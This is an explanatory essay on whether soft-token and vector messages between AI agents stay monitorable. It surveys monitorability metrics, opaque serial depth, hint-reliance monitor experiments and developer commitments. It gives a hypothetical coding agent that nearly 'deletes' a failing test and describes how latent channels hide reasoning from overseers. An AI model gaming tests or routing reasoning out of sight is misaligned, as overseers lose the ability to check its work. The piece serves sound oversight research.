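*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring the legibility of written reasoning, meaning whether a reader can follow it, and its coverage, meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A soft token's top tokens can be legible and still cover only part of what the receiving model gets.

Soft tokens can also show an overseer information that text omits. Suppose a coding agent is about to describe how it will deal with a failing test, and its next-token distribution has 0.55 on "fix" and 0.40 on "delete". A text message might contain only "fix", while the soft token's weights would show that the agent came close to saying "delete".

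But this is a reason to record the distribution, not to send it. A developer can have the agent send "fix" as text and log the probabilities. The overseer then sees both words and knows that the receiver got only one.

The opposite worry is that monitoring can create what Korbak and colleagues call "a false sense of safety" when harmful reasoning doesn't appear in the text. Soft tokens could make this worse, because an overseer can always print some words from them, whether or not those words explain what the receiver does. The risk is hypothetical so far, since no study has shown a receiver using the low-probability tokens in a mixture in context.

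*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, does not count soft tokens as readable. The paper measures the longest path a calculation can take through a system without passing through something readable. It counts ordinary tokens as readable because models first learn to use them by imitating human writing. It excludes the mixtures used in Soft Thinking and sums of several sampled tokens' embeddings. A model never sees such sums in its original training, and they have no clear equivalent in natural language.

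For a standard transformer, Redwood gives the depth as roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here d is the width of the hidden state, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 36 layers, d = 4,096 and n = 32,768, the depth is 36 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,880. If the model writes 400 ordinary tokens, the depth stays at 2,880, because every token interrupts the path. If it generates 400 soft tokens in a row, the depth is about 400 times as large, or 1.15 million. According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000.

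This measure ignores how much information gets through. A soft token with 99.9% of its weight on one word counts as opaque, while ordinary text counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has made it incomprehensible. Redwood accepts these errors because it wants a criterion people can apply before training starts. Counting soft tokens as opaque is probably too strict for untrained models, which mostly follow the top token, but training may teach a model to use the other tokens in the mixture.

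### How well monitors detect reliance on a hint

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and latent reasoning. They added a hint to each question in which the user suggests the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. A monitor that saw only the run with the hint had to detect this reliance.

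All the models were versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answered directly, one wrote out short reasoning steps, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in six hidden states. The researchers first trained all of them to use hints, because giving CODI and SIM-CoT the correct answer as a hint had lowered their accuracy on maths problems.

The table shows how well the trained monitors detected hint reliance. Each score is the probability that the monitor rates a random case of hint reliance above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The vocabulary readout lists the top ten tokens for each hidden state. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the answer. Problems in the "familiar" columns are like those the monitors trained on, while problems in the "new" columns come from other datasets.

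| Model and what the monitor reads | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Everyday questions, familiar | Everyday questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning: answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Written reasoning: reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: answer and vocabulary readout | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
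| CODI: probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written or latent. The probe results mostly support this.

Written reasoning helped the monitor in maths because it often contradicted the answer. One model calculated 80 in its last step and then answered 60, the hinted number. Such mismatches appeared in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On everyday questions the gap was smaller, at 26% and 7%, because a model can easily write a plausible argument for any option. Forcing a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from random questions raised the monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

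The readout seems to close most of the gap in maths, raising CODI's score from 0.81 to 0.89, but it added only 0.02 on the new maths problems. SIM-CoT showed the same pattern, and its most common readout tokens on those problems were "answer" and its variants. The score of the monitor that read written reasoning fell less, from 0.92 to 0.89. Vocabulary readouts may therefore work well only on the kind of problem the monitor was trained on.

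The scores also need caution because the hint was always correct, so hint reliance occurred exactly when the model got a question right with the hint and wrong without it. A monitor could partly predict this from how hard the question looked, which may be why the answer alone was enough for a score of 0.87 on the model that did no reasoning.

Trained monitors also need labelled examples, which the researchers got by running every question twice. An overseer looking for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour wouldn't have such examples. When the reasoning was written out, Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model, scored 0.88 as a monitor on the familiar maths problems with only instructions.

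CODI and SIM-CoT use hidden states, and nobody seems to have run this comparison with soft tokens. An overseer with the weights wouldn't need to estimate which tokens went into a message, but would still have to find out whether those tokens revealed the hint.

### What readability costs in accuracy and length

The argument for giving up text depends on what models gain from doing so. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of message in two-round debates between three agents. HyLaT's own messages combine six hidden states, meant to carry the reasoning, with a short text answer.

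Training has two stages. In the first, a single model learns to produce the six vectors and then the answer. It also writes out the full reasoning in a parallel pass, and training pushes the activations just before the answer to match across the two passes. In the second stage, the model practises debates in which its input includes other agents' vectors. Without this stage, 22% of its replies had format errors.

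The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on eight question-answering tests. The last three columns are for models trained on the same data. "Vectors" means that the agents exchanged only hidden states until the final round.

| Model | Text, untrained | CIPHER, untrained | Text, trained | Vectors, trained | HyLaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5 | 49.8 | 58.4 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
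| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.2 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 52.8 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 56.7 |

CIPHER made little difference. Its messages were about as long as text messages, averaging 1,138 tokens per question compared with 1,248 for text on the smaller Llama, and 691 compared with 552 on Qwen. These experiments are a weak test of rich mixtures, though, because their standard temperature was 0.2, which makes most soft tokens close to ordinary ones.

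HyLaT performed about as well as trained text with far shorter messages. For the 1B model, it needed 72 tokens and 1.5 seconds per question, compared with 505 tokens and 5.5 seconds for trained text. HyLaT puts explanations into vectors and leaves conclusions in text. Mou and colleagues present this as a balance between efficiency and transparency, since people can still read the conclusions. But an overseer can no longer read the explanations, which Korbak and colleagues most want to see, and Mou and colleagues write that the latent channel "remains opaque".

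It's also unclear how much the vectors contribute. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers added moderate noise to them. When HyLaT agents went without text in the first round, their accuracy fell from 57.8% to 50.3%, although they hadn't been trained for this. The researchers didn't test a debate in which agents exchange only the short answers. If agents in that debate were as accurate as HyLaT agents, the vectors would be unnecessary.

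A more readable option is a short list of tokens with rounded weights. If the program rounds the weights before they are used, "tea 0.6, coffee 0.3, soup 0.1" is the entire message, with no tail of unlikely tokens that could hide information. For Qwen3.5 4B, five tokens with weights in tenths take up about 110 bits per position, compared with 18 for a sampled token. The overseer still has to read up to five entries at every position, and training could give the words unusual meanings.

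| Message | What an overseer can read | Length | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Everything the receiver gets | Full length | The baseline for the other three |
| Short list with rounded weights | Every token and weight | Probably similar to text | No direct test. J-Comm's soft tokens, with up to ten tokens and unrounded weights, beat text on four of seven tests |
| Unrestricted mixture | The top tokens, with a tail too long to read | Similar to text | Small gains for CIPHER in its original tests, and −0.5 to +1.2 points in Mou and colleagues' tests |
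| Vectors paired with text | The conclusion | A tenth to a seventh of trained text | −0.6 to +2.1 points for HyLaT against trained text |

The closest evidence on rounding comes from Multiplex Thinking, where equal weights did about as well as exact probabilities. The model in that study was reading its own messages, so a receiver with different embeddings might respond differently. These results give developers little reason to send an unrestricted mixture, because it is about as long as text, is much harder to read, and has only a small and inconsistent advantage in accuracy.

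### What developers have said

In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advises developers to create standard tests of how well overseers can monitor a model's reasoning, and to report the results. It also advises them, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". The brief does not recommend that developers publish the reasoning itself.

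OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes 13 such evaluations in 24 environments, intended to measure monitorability so that it can be preserved. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training and behavioural tests.

Measuring monitorability doesn't guarantee that it will last. Redwood Research reports that the chain of thought of OpenAI's Astra is substantially less monitorable than that of the company's earlier models. The cause is unclear, but Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with a change in architecture.

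These statements focus on models' reasoning, and no developer seems to have publicly promised to keep messages between agents in text. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies disclose whether their agents exchange latent messages, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of each other's caches. Outside experts would verify the reports, which would also cover internal models at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. Companies would publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability.

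Korbak and colleagues likewise ask developers to weigh monitorability when they choose an architecture. But they advise against committing unconditionally to preserve today's chains of thought, because some ways of supervising the reasoning might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify the loss of visibility.

In the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in vectors), one participant favours a more flexible rule. Developers could switch to vectors as long as they could still monitor their models, whether by reading text, interpreting internal states or some other method. If the switch broke the monitoring, they could reverse it. Under such a rule, a developer who wanted to use soft tokens would have to show that an overseer could catch problems in the messages, not just print the top tokens.
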